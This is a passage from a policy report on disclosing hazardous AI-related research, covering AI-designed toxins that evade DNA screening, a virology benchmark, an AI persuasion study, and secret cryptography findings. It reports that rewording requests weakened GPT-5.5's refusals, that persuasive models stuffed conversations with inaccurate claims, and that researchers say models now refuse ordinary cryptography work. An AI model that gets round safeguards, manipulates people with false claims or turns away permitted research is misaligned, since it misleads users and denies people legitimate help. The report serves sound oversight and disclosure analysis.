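A study of DNA-screening software shows how scientists can publish a risky result and restrict only part of it. Companies that make DNA to order use this software to compare each order with known dangerous sequences. In 2023 Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft, with David Baker of the University of Washington, used AI to write new sequences for a known toxin. They sent the sequences to four companies, and virtually all of the sequences passed the screening, according to The Tech (2025), the student newspaper of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The three brought a paper on this work to a workshop that October, where the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council told them they probably shouldn't distribute it.

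*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which researchers used freely available AI tools to redesign many dangerous proteins on a computer. They ran the designs through the screening software used by DNA companies, and thousands got through. The researchers worked confidentially for ten months with DNA companies, biosecurity groups and policymakers, following the practice in computer security of keeping a flaw secret until a fix is ready. The software's makers developed patches that greatly improved detection of the designs most likely to work. *Science* published the paper on 2 October 2025, after most of the industry had adopted the patches.

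The authors still had to decide what to do with the data, so they consulted government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts, who disagreed. Some wanted everything published so that other researchers could repeat and extend the work, and some wanted to hold more back. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* explains the compromise. The paper is public, but anyone who wants the sensitive data and code must apply to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva. The American non-profit NTI launched IBBIS as an independent body in February 2024 (NTI, 2024).

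IBBIS sorts the material into tiers, from low-risk summaries through sensitive technical data to the most critical software. Applicants say who they are, who employs them and why they want the material. A committee of biosecurity experts decides whether they are legitimate scientists doing relevant work. Before receiving anything, approved applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise not to disclose the material. The rules also allow IBBIS to release data once the danger has passed, and to transfer the material to another trusted organisation if IBBIS closes.

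The bird-flu researchers of 2012 had no such service, because no American agency would run one. The authors found a host before they published, and Microsoft gave it an endowment so that the service wouldn't depend on yearly grants. The host's location also helps, because a scientist in Indonesia or France doesn't have to ask the US government for the data. But the authors had an easier problem than the flu researchers, because there was a patch for the flaw they had found and no equivalent way to protect people against a new strain of flu.

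There is little public evidence of how well the store works. Microsoft's account leaves out how many people have applied, how many IBBIS has rejected, how long decisions take and whether rejected applicants can appeal. IBBIS staff also contributed to the research, so a scientist who wanted the data to challenge the study would need approval from people connected with it. IBBIS could address much of this concern by publishing yearly figures and its reasons for refusals.

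Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues have at least continued to use it. In July 2026 they put the data from a harder test there, which they describe in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (2026). They took 5,505 proteins from the earlier study, nearly all redesigned, and derived about 700,000 short sequences from them to see whether the patched software would still flag the fragments. Two of the four programs did well without further changes, and upgrades improved the others. The researchers, who work in the United States, Britain and Switzerland, warned that better design tools could eventually defeat this kind of screening.

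James Diggans, a co-author who works for a DNA company, said at a workshop reported by the National Academies that "we need more formal norms around how we draw lines" between significant information hazards and the rest. Developers also lack such norms for the data they use to train biological AI models. According to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), the researcher Jassi Pannu thinks legitimate scientists should have access to risky data but that nobody should post it where people can download it anonymously. Pannu said some developers are guessing which data are dangerous because they lack expert guidance. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) proposes controlling access to the tools as well.

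### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio also keeps its best-known test, the Virology Capabilities Test, private but publishes the scores. Its questions are about what went wrong in a laboratory experiment, or what the researcher should do next. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes how 68 experts wrote more than 500 questions from their own experience. Other experts reviewed the questions without knowing who wrote them, and SecureBio dropped any that a non-expert could answer by searching the web. That left 322 questions, 221 of which include an image.

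The human experts answered only questions that matched their own specialities, and averaged 22.1%. The models did much better:

| Model | Score on the whole test | Share of experts it beat on their own questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 version | 33.6% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | 81% |
| OpenAI's o3 | 43.8% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5, before its release in April 2026 | 52.0% | 100% |

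The last column gives the fairer comparison, because the model and the expert answered the same questions in it. The GPT-5.5 result comes from a later report, in which SecureBio notes that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had already beaten every expert.

The human scores are low partly because the answer key records what several virologists agreed on, so an expert with a different but workable method loses the mark. SecureBio suggests that models do well because they have absorbed the views of the whole field. The test can't show whether someone with an AI model would succeed in the lab. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, considered the test much more informative than two other common biology tests, but said a high score is still ambiguous because making a weapon also takes equipment and physical skill.

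SecureBio keeps the questions private for two reasons, the more practical being to keep them out of developers' training data. In guidance for scientists writing questions for a laboratory test of this kind, SecureBio said the test would not be open access, but that it might give conditional access to organisations with a record of handling such data responsibly. It also keeps some questions entirely to itself. If a model does much better on the shared questions than on these, the shared ones have probably leaked.

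The other reason is danger, though this seems weaker for most of the questions, because the test covers standard methods that scientists use every day and SecureBio left out a small amount of material it judged too hazardous. Still, a collection of several hundred expert solutions to the problems that most often stop virologists would be useful to someone who wanted to cause harm.

Secrecy also makes SecureBio's answers harder to check. SecureBio noticed that models consistently gave different answers from its own on a few questions. The models may be right, but a virologist who could settle the matter needs permission to see the questions. SecureBio decides for itself who gets that permission, while in the protein study outsiders can at least apply to a committee.

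### Why AISI published its persuasion study

AISI took the opposite approach to a different danger, that AI models could manipulate political opinion. Researchers from AISI, Oxford, the London School of Economics, Stanford and MIT wrote *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). Like the protein study, the paper appeared in *Science*, but the researchers made all their code and the materials needed to repeat the work public online.

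The experiments involved 76,977 adults in Britain, 19 AI models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked with a model that tried to change their mind, and rated their agreement again. The researchers compared them with a control group that had no such conversation. The persuasive conversations moved opinion by 9.4 points on average, and the most effective combinations of model, training and instructions moved it by 15.9. A month later, among people who had talked to GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

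Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than one point. Models were most persuasive when they packed the conversation with factual claims, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. In the most persuasive conversations, 29.7% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% on average. The researchers also trained a "reward model" to predict which of several replies would change someone's mind most. With it, a small model that anyone can download became about as persuasive as the standard GPT-4o of August 2024.

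Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the last result could help a propagandist. Their paper doesn't explain why they published the method anyway, but Shevlane and Dafoe's questions suggest several good reasons. The study added little that a determined campaigner couldn't work out, since the models were already on sale or free to download and the best tactic was to give people plenty of facts. The defenders, who are voters, journalists and election officials, also had no patch they could install quietly before publication, and they can respond only to what they know. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* said there was little evidence that anyone was using such systems maliciously at scale.

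The team couldn't have published the reward model, which was the most useful component, because it was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI kept the weights. A propagandist would have to collect thousands of conversations and train another reward model.

The effect may also be smaller in everyday life than in the experiment. An outside expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain pointed out that the participants were all in Britain, were paid, and knew they were taking part in a study. Outside an experiment, few people may want to spend nine minutes arguing about policy with a chatbot.

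Openness will be harder to justify if the models keep improving. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary people, winners of a persuasion contest and elite debaters, four of them world champions. A method that made a model with that level of skill more persuasive would be more valuable to a hostile government than the methods of 2025. Three bodies, at Oxford, AISI and MIT, approved the earlier study, but university ethics committees mainly protect the people who take part. Someone should also be responsible for asking who might misuse the results.

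### Whether academics can be independent

Academics need a developer's permission to study unreleased models, unlike Hackenburg and colleagues, who tested models that were already available. Critics say this gives the developer too much influence. The developer chooses who gets access, which version they see and for how long. It can also decline to invite a critic again, so researchers who depend on the next invitation may soften their conclusions without being asked.

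Ho and Berg, writing for the research group Epoch AI, showed in June 2025 how little outsiders could check without such access. They looked for what eight developers had published about their own tests for biological risk and found nothing from four of them. The others often gave so few details that readers had to trust the results, even though companies have an incentive to test or report too little. Fear of helping terrorists explained some of the secrecy, but one company also left out the range of possible scores on a test, which would not help an attacker. Ho and Berg thought outside testers deserved more trust, but noted that these testers may not get the newest models before release.

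SecureBio, an independent tester, had access to GPT-5.5 for eight days in April 2026. OpenAI had turned off the filters around the model but not the refusals it had learned in training, and it refused so many of the protein-design tasks that SecureBio couldn't draw firm conclusions from them. Only OpenAI could have made that part of the evidence stronger, but SecureBio published all of this in its own report, so readers can see how weak it is.

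Money can also affect independence. SecureBio licenses its tests to several leading developers and has supplied them with lists of dangerous subjects to remove from training data. It never accepts funding that depends on the results, and it discloses who paid for each assessment. These are good rules, but SecureBio still relies on developers for access and part of its income, which gives it some reason to stay on friendly terms with them.

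Somebody has to vet the people who use a dangerous model, but it needn't be the developer. A committee like the one at IBBIS could choose the researchers, and the developer could object to an applicant only on stated security grounds. AISI could do the vetting for British universities if its agreements with developers allowed it.

Academics can also avoid the problem by studying models with published weights, which no company can take back. These models trail the best closed ones by several months, at least in hacking. Researchers studying how persuasion works can tolerate that delay, but it is too long for anyone trying to warn the public about a model that is about to be released.

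Other proposals would protect researchers who test public models without an invitation. Developers' terms of use often forbid attempts to get round safeguards, so a researcher who tries could lose their account or be sued. Since 2024 AI researchers have called for a "safe harbour", in which companies promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith, report what they find and avoid harming anyone. SecureBio found that rewording a request could weaken GPT-5.5's refusals, and a safe harbour would let any careful academic look for similar weaknesses.

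A criminal could pose as a researcher to claim safe harbour, though asking researchers to register their plans beforehand with a university or another independent body would make that harder. A company could also withdraw its promise, and the promise wouldn't prevent prosecution, so lasting protection would require a change in the law. Even then, a safe harbour would only cover models that researchers can already use and wouldn't give them access to unreleased ones.

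### Checks before a transatlantic project starts

Suppose a professor in London and another in Boston want to study an unreleased American model. They should first list everyone who will see the model or its results, including visiting students and computer staff, with each person's citizenship and permanent residence. The American university can then check who needs an export licence. The British university may have to clear some foreign researchers under UK rules for sensitive subjects. The professors should also find out whether they will have to keep any findings secret, because the American exclusion for fundamental research may not cover secret findings.

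Next, the researchers should read their funders' terms. Many public funders expect researchers to publish their papers and share their data, while the developer may require them to keep both private. If the terms conflict, the team needs a written exception before it accepts the money or the model. An exception is very hard to negotiate afterwards, when the funder expects a dataset that the developer won't release.

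The contract should give the developer a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, to review a draft, because without a deadline the developer could block a paper by never finishing its review. It should let the developer remove confidential business information but not embarrassing results, and it should name someone outside the company to decide whether a finding is too dangerous to publish.

For storage, universities can adapt the rules they already use for medical data. Stony Brook University's *NIH Controlled-Access Data* tells researchers to check who may see the data, where they may store and process them, how to report a breach, and whether they must return or destroy the data at the end. It also warns them not to assume the same safeguards suit every dataset. When two universities collaborate, keeping the material at one leaves only one system to secure, but the team should ask a lawyer whether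 the other's remote access counts as an export.

The team also has to plan for losing the model suddenly, as users of Fable 5 did in June 2026. A doctoral student's thesis shouldn't depend on the model, because a company or a government can switch it off. The contract should let the researchers keep and publish what they have already found. They should save the model's answers as they go, with the exact version and settings, and have an open-weight model ready so they can continue the work.

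## Reporting sensitive results

A tester who finds something dangerous has to decide whom to tell, in what order and in how much detail. If a model finds a flaw in hospital software, the company that makes the software needs the full details and the hospitals need to know when to install the fix, but nobody else needs the attack code. Deciding who should be told what is harder when the finding is that a model is good at attacking software in general, because no single company can fix that.

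### Five ways to report a result

| Form of report | Who learns what | When it works best | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private warning | Those who can fix the problem get the full details | One company can make the repair | The company may do nothing |
| Government briefing | Officials get the details, or enough to act | Many industries have to respond at once | A spy agency may prefer to use the weakness |
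| Restricted report | Vetted outsiders get the methods and data | Somebody needs to repeat the work | Vetting is slow, and any reader could leak it |
| Public summary without methods | Everyone gets the conclusion | Users have to protect themselves | Readers can't check it, but experts may guess the rest |
| Full publication after a delay | Everyone gets everything | Most users have installed a fix | Attackers can go after those who haven't |

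Testers often use several of these in turn, and the order affects who has time to prepare. In June 2017 researchers at Google told Intel and other chipmakers about Meltdown and Spectre, flaws in most modern processors. The companies worked on repairs in secret for seven months. Intel later told Congress that it hadn't informed the US government's cyber officials before the news leaked in January 2018. Those officials therefore had no advance warning to help them protect their own networks.

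A developer that reports a flaw only to a government can't be sure that anyone will fix it. The NSA spies on foreign communications as well as protecting American networks, and an unrepaired flaw may help it spy. GCHQ, the NCSC's parent agency, has the same two jobs. The US and British governments have both published procedures for deciding whether to pass on a flaw or keep it for their own use.

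### Coordinated vulnerability disclosure

Most of these options come from computer security, where the usual practice is coordinated vulnerability disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw reports it privately to the product's maker and sets a deadline for fixing it, since the maker might otherwise never do so. The maker confirms the flaw and releases a fix, and the researcher then publishes the details.

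Two well-known organisations set these deadlines:

- The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which passes reports between researchers and makers, normally publishes after 45 days, whether or not a fix exists.
- Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used products, allows 90 days. If the maker releases a fix in time, the team normally waits another 30 days before publishing technical details, so that users can install it. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the maker gets only 7 days.

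Researchers make exceptions when a repair is unusually slow. In early 2017 a team led from Masaryk University in the Czech Republic found that some chips made by Infineon produced weak encryption keys. About 750,000 Estonian identity cards contained the affected chips. The team gave Infineon eight months before announcing the flaw in October and releasing a tool for checking keys. It waited about two more weeks to publish the paper explaining the attack. Before the paper appeared, the cryptographers Daniel J. Bernstein and Tanja Lange worked out the attack from the announcement.

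The practice works well for a common kind of AI result, a way round a model's safeguards, because the tester can report it to the developer, which can fix it centrally. It works less well when a model finds thousands of flaws at once. A 90-day deadline is reasonable for one report, but a volunteer who receives 50 in a week may be unable to meet it. And if a model can help someone make a virus, there may never be a fix, so testers need a date for reviewing their decision about publishing rather than a publication deadline.

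### What system cards and institute reports leave out

OpenAI's o1 is an example of a model that both its developer and governments have publicly reported on. OpenAI released its system card on 5 December 2024, and the American and British institutes published their joint report on 18 December.

| | OpenAI's system card | The institutes' joint report |
|---|---|---|
| Overall judgement | Medium risk for persuasion and for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; low for hacking and for acting autonomously | No risk rating; compares o1 with earlier models |
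| Hacking | Success rates on public exercises at three levels of difficulty | US: 45% of 40 public exercises, against 35% for the best comparison model. UK: 36% of exercises at apprentice level, against 46% |
| Safeguards | Results of attempts to get round them | Left out |
| Test questions | Describes the tests, with some examples | US hacking exercises public; most British ones private |
| Work by outsiders | Summarises findings from Apollo Research and METR; leaves out the institutes' results | Consists of the institutes' own results |
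| Stated limits | No classified information used in the nuclear tests | Preliminary work, done in limited time |

OpenAI mentioned in its card that the two institutes had tested a version of o1 and that their results weren't included, but didn't explain why. Launch-day readers saw a low rating for hacking without the governments' evidence. That evidence came out 13 days later and was mixed, because o1 beat the other models on the American exercises but did worse than one of them on the British ones. It doesn't contradict OpenAI's rating, but it would have helped readers judge how certain the rating was.

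The omission in the nuclear tests did less harm, because OpenAI explained that its lack of classified information limited its assessment. The institutes had a good reason to keep most of the British questions private, but outsiders could therefore repeat only the American half of the hacking tests.

California's SB 53 allows large developers to remove material from the safety documents they must publish, for instance to protect trade secrets or public safety. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

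### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Browsers, banks and messaging apps protect data with mathematical problems that are easy to set but extremely hard to solve. Much of this protection relies on two long-established systems, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. A large quantum computer could break both, so the US standards agency NIST has published replacements, known as post-quantum standards, that rely on different mathematics.

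In July 2026, Anthropic openly published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which described two attacks that researchers found with Claude Mythos Preview. One was on HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme, and the other was on a shortened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected systems in use.

In November Anthropic had a more alarming result, a quantum attack on lattices, the kind of mathematics behind the new NIST standards. It showed the work to several outside cryptographers on 16 November and published it two weeks later, on the same day that the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). CIRG found that the attack needed vastly more computing than the best earlier attacks on the standards, and even those were far from practical.

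Anthropic and OpenAI were much more secretive about their next findings. While testing unreleased models "in recent months", researchers at each company separately found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported them to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when, according to the joint statement that Anthropic (2026) later published.

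The public first heard of the discoveries on 2 December, when the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. It said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some systems in current use, and that the discoveries and quantum computers together posed a "significant threat" (quoted in Tsai (2026), *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). But the same day the NSA and two other US agencies said in a joint statement that there was no "immediate and widespread threat".

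Britain confirmed the discovery on 3 December. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told journalists that it was new, valid and separate from Anthropic's lattice work, as Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. The NCSC had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. Whitehouse wouldn't name the algorithms and referred questions about the secrecy to the NSA. He didn't expect criminals to be able to exploit the weakness, and noted that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic.

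In their joint statement on 5 December, the two companies said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, didn't affect the post-quantum standards and weren't an immediate threat to the public. They named no algorithm and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Both companies would finish moving their systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years later.

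Britain therefore got its information through its intelligence agency's secret links, not from a test by AISI. This information was enough for the NCSC to confirm the warning, but not to explain it. It isn't clear how much notice the NCSC had, or whether the EU had any.

### How much the warnings gave away

The NSA had to tell network operators which systems to check, though it didn't name the weak algorithms. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026), a cryptography engineer, studied the list of systems, which covered nearly all elliptic curves except two large ones, P-384 and P-521. The NSA also accepted RSA and P-384 as stopgaps. Valsorda concluded the same day that the widely used 256-bit curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought".

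The inference is plausible but not certain. The NSA tied its list to existing guidelines, so its approved curves may already have excluded 256-bit ones. The stronger evidence is that the agency allowed an older, shorter form of RSA in some existing systems but made no similar stopgap allowance for 256-bit curves. The Financial Times later reported that the findings didn't break that form of RSA, according to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026), which also fits Valsorda's reading.

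Tsai also quotes Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed but couldn't share all the details. Prince told people to assume the warning covered anything using RSA or elliptic curves. An engineer who followed his advice would avoid RSA, but might use it for a while if they followed Valsorda instead. The secrecy may have slowed attackers slightly, but it also left defenders unsure what to replace first.

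The mixed messages also caused Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies to plunge and left even security experts struggling to judge the danger, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026). The companies and the government coordinated their statements on 5 December partly to calm people down.

Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, argues that responsible communication sometimes means waiting. CIRG's website appeared shortly before its assessment of the lattice work, listing respected cryptographers and promising a statement. People took the review group's existence as a sign of catastrophe. Waiting was good advice then because the full results came out within days, but it is harder to follow when nobody has said when the details will come.

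Secrecy is also particularly harmful in cryptography because spies can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them later, as the NSA warned. People who keep using a weak system because no one has named it may lose those secrets even if the attack isn't practical for years. Publishing the method would be worse for them in the short term, but naming the affected systems would help them immediately. Skilled attackers would have learned little from the names after Valsorda's post.

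The government may also have wanted to limit the research itself. *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (Grubbs, 2026) cites a Financial Times report of 4 December that the NSA had asked the leading AI companies to pause their search for such weaknesses, except in small groups working with the agency. In their joint statement, the companies announced stronger safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

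Grubbs, an academic cryptographer, accepts that the safety concerns are legitimate but fears that such limits could stifle independent research. Some of his colleagues say models now refuse ordinary work they would have helped with a few weeks earlier. Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner, makes a related point in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026), which the companies cited for the view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. That is a strong objection to a long pause, since open-weight models may catch up within months. A short pause on one type of attack is easier to defend, provided someone says when it will end.

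### What outsiders can verify

Outsiders have good reason to believe that the weaknesses exist. Two rival companies reported finding them separately, and the NCSC called the discovery valid. But the NCSC learned of it from its American partner and may not have reproduced the work, so its confirmation isn't a fully independent check. The companies are bringing forward an expensive change to their own systems, which is better evidence of urgency than a statement would be.

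Outsiders can't check how serious the weaknesses are. They also can't check the companies' claim to have reported them "promptly", because the exact discovery dates are secret. The companies could fix this with little effort by publishing a hash of a dated description, as Anthropic does for software flaws. A hash published now would stop them from changing their account later, though it couldn't prove when they made the discovery.

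The blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains that some types of result are easier for others to check than others. Anthropic's attack on a weaker version of HAWK takes a few hours to run, so anyone with the code can confirm that it recovers secret keys. The AES result is a subtler speed-up, which makes it harder to check. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, can help with such results, but human experts often still have to confirm that the theorem it checked means what the researchers claim.

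A company that has found a practical attack can demonstrate it without handing over the code. An outsider creates a new key pair, publishes the public key and destroys the secret key. If the company can then sign a message that should require the secret key, it must have a way to break the system. But the attack may need too much computing power to run, in which case the company would need another kind of proof.

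### Proving a result without revealing the method

A zero-knowledge proof lets one person convince another that a claim is true without revealing why it is true. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in 1985.

Suppose Alice says she has coloured a complicated map with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match. Bob doubts her, but she doesn't want to show him her colouring.

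1. Alice randomly swaps the colours, so that all the red countries might become blue, and covers every country.
2. Bob picks one border, and Alice uncovers the countries on either side.
3. If the two colours differ, Alice passes the round. She covers the map, swaps the colours again, and Bob picks another border.

Bob learns nothing about the solution, because he only ever sees two different colours chosen at random. But if Alice has no solution, at least one border must have the same colour on both sides. On a map with *m* borders, Bob has at least a 1 in *m* chance of finding it each time, so the chance that a cheat survives *n* rounds is at most

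(1 − 1/*m*)ⁿ

With 100 borders, a cheat has at most about a 1 in 23,000 chance of passing 1,000 rounds, and about 1 in 500 million of passing 2,000.

If a computer can quickly check a claim's proof, computer scientists can turn the claim into a puzzle like this. That includes claims such as "I know a program that breaks this cipher on these test cases". Practical systems use more efficient methods, with digital codes in place of the covers. In *Cheesecloth* (2023), researchers proved in this way that they knew how to trigger real software flaws, including Heartbleed in the encryption library OpenSSL. The flaws were already public, so this was a demonstration rather than a real disclosure.

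In March 2026, Google researchers reported a more efficient way for a future quantum computer to break 256-bit elliptic curves, in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*. They published an estimate of the machine the attack would need but withheld its detailed design, and released a zero-knowledge proof to support their claim.

Anthropic and OpenAI could perhaps do the same, but they would have to name the system they had weakened, because a zero-knowledge proof hides the method but not the claim. They would also have to choose the type of proof carefully, because some popular types rely on elliptic curves, and a company that had secretly broken those curves might be able to forge a proof.

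The technique is much less useful for other dangerous capabilities. A computer can't check a claim that a model would help a novice make a virus, because the evidence comes from experiments with people. Somebody outside the company has to read the full results instead.

### Duties to report and limits on speaking

Developers must report some incidents to the authorities. California's SB 53 gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if lives are in immediate danger. The EU sets its own deadlines. In October 2026 the Super Intelligence Force, a US government task force led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, also demanded security-incident reports. That month the NSA and other agencies published advice on preparing for and managing such incidents.

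These reports go to officials, who may not pass them on to the public or to allies. If an American developer told only the US government about an accident like AISI's in July, a British institute using the same test setup might repeat the mistake. Officials could prevent this by sharing a short account of the cause with other testers, without the company's name or details of the attack.

Employees may also know things their company hasn't reported. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. The three disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over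 AI risks* (2026).

The dispute was partly about METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI agents. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

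Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers may have broken a confidentiality rule while doing what they thought their work required, and the rule may have been too strict for that work. Outsiders can't judge this without seeing the rule and the messages. Either way, OpenAI's remaining staff now have a reason to tell evaluators less, and evaluators depend on them to explain what the company's documents leave out.

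SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic dangers to California's attorney general, to federal authorities or to colleagues with the power to investigate. It doesn't list outside evaluators among those recipients. A developer and an evaluator could avoid many disputes by agreeing in writing which employees may talk to the evaluator, which subjects are off limits and who decides doubtful cases. The evaluator should also be free to publish the list of forbidden subjects, so that readers know where its conclusions are weakest.

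### Signs of a poor report

Readers who can't see what a report withholds can still check whether it gives a reason. An omission without one is a bad sign, and OpenAI gave none when it left the institutes' results out of the o1 system card. Citing only "security" isn't much better. A useful explanation makes clear whether publishing the missing material would help an attacker, expose a trade secret or break a promise to a government, and whether the material would change the report's conclusion.

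Another problem is that Anthropic and OpenAI gave no date for reviewing what to publish about their cryptography findings. Both expect to have moved their systems to the new standards by the middle of 2027, and they could reconsider then. They might still have to withhold the method, since the NCSC gives even the highest-priority British systems until the end of 2030 to move. In that case they could at least name the affected algorithms and set another review date. The NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) warns that cryptography is developing faster than organisations are used to, which is a reason to review such decisions often.

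It is also a bad sign if no outsider has read the full version. The US government knows about the December findings, but the NSA has its own uses for a broken cipher, so it isn't a neutral judge of how long to keep one secret. For the lattice results, Anthropic consulted independent cryptographers, who soon corrected the most alarming interpretations. The companies could ask a few members of CIRG to read the December findings in confidence and publish a short statement on which systems are at risk and how urgently people need to replace them.
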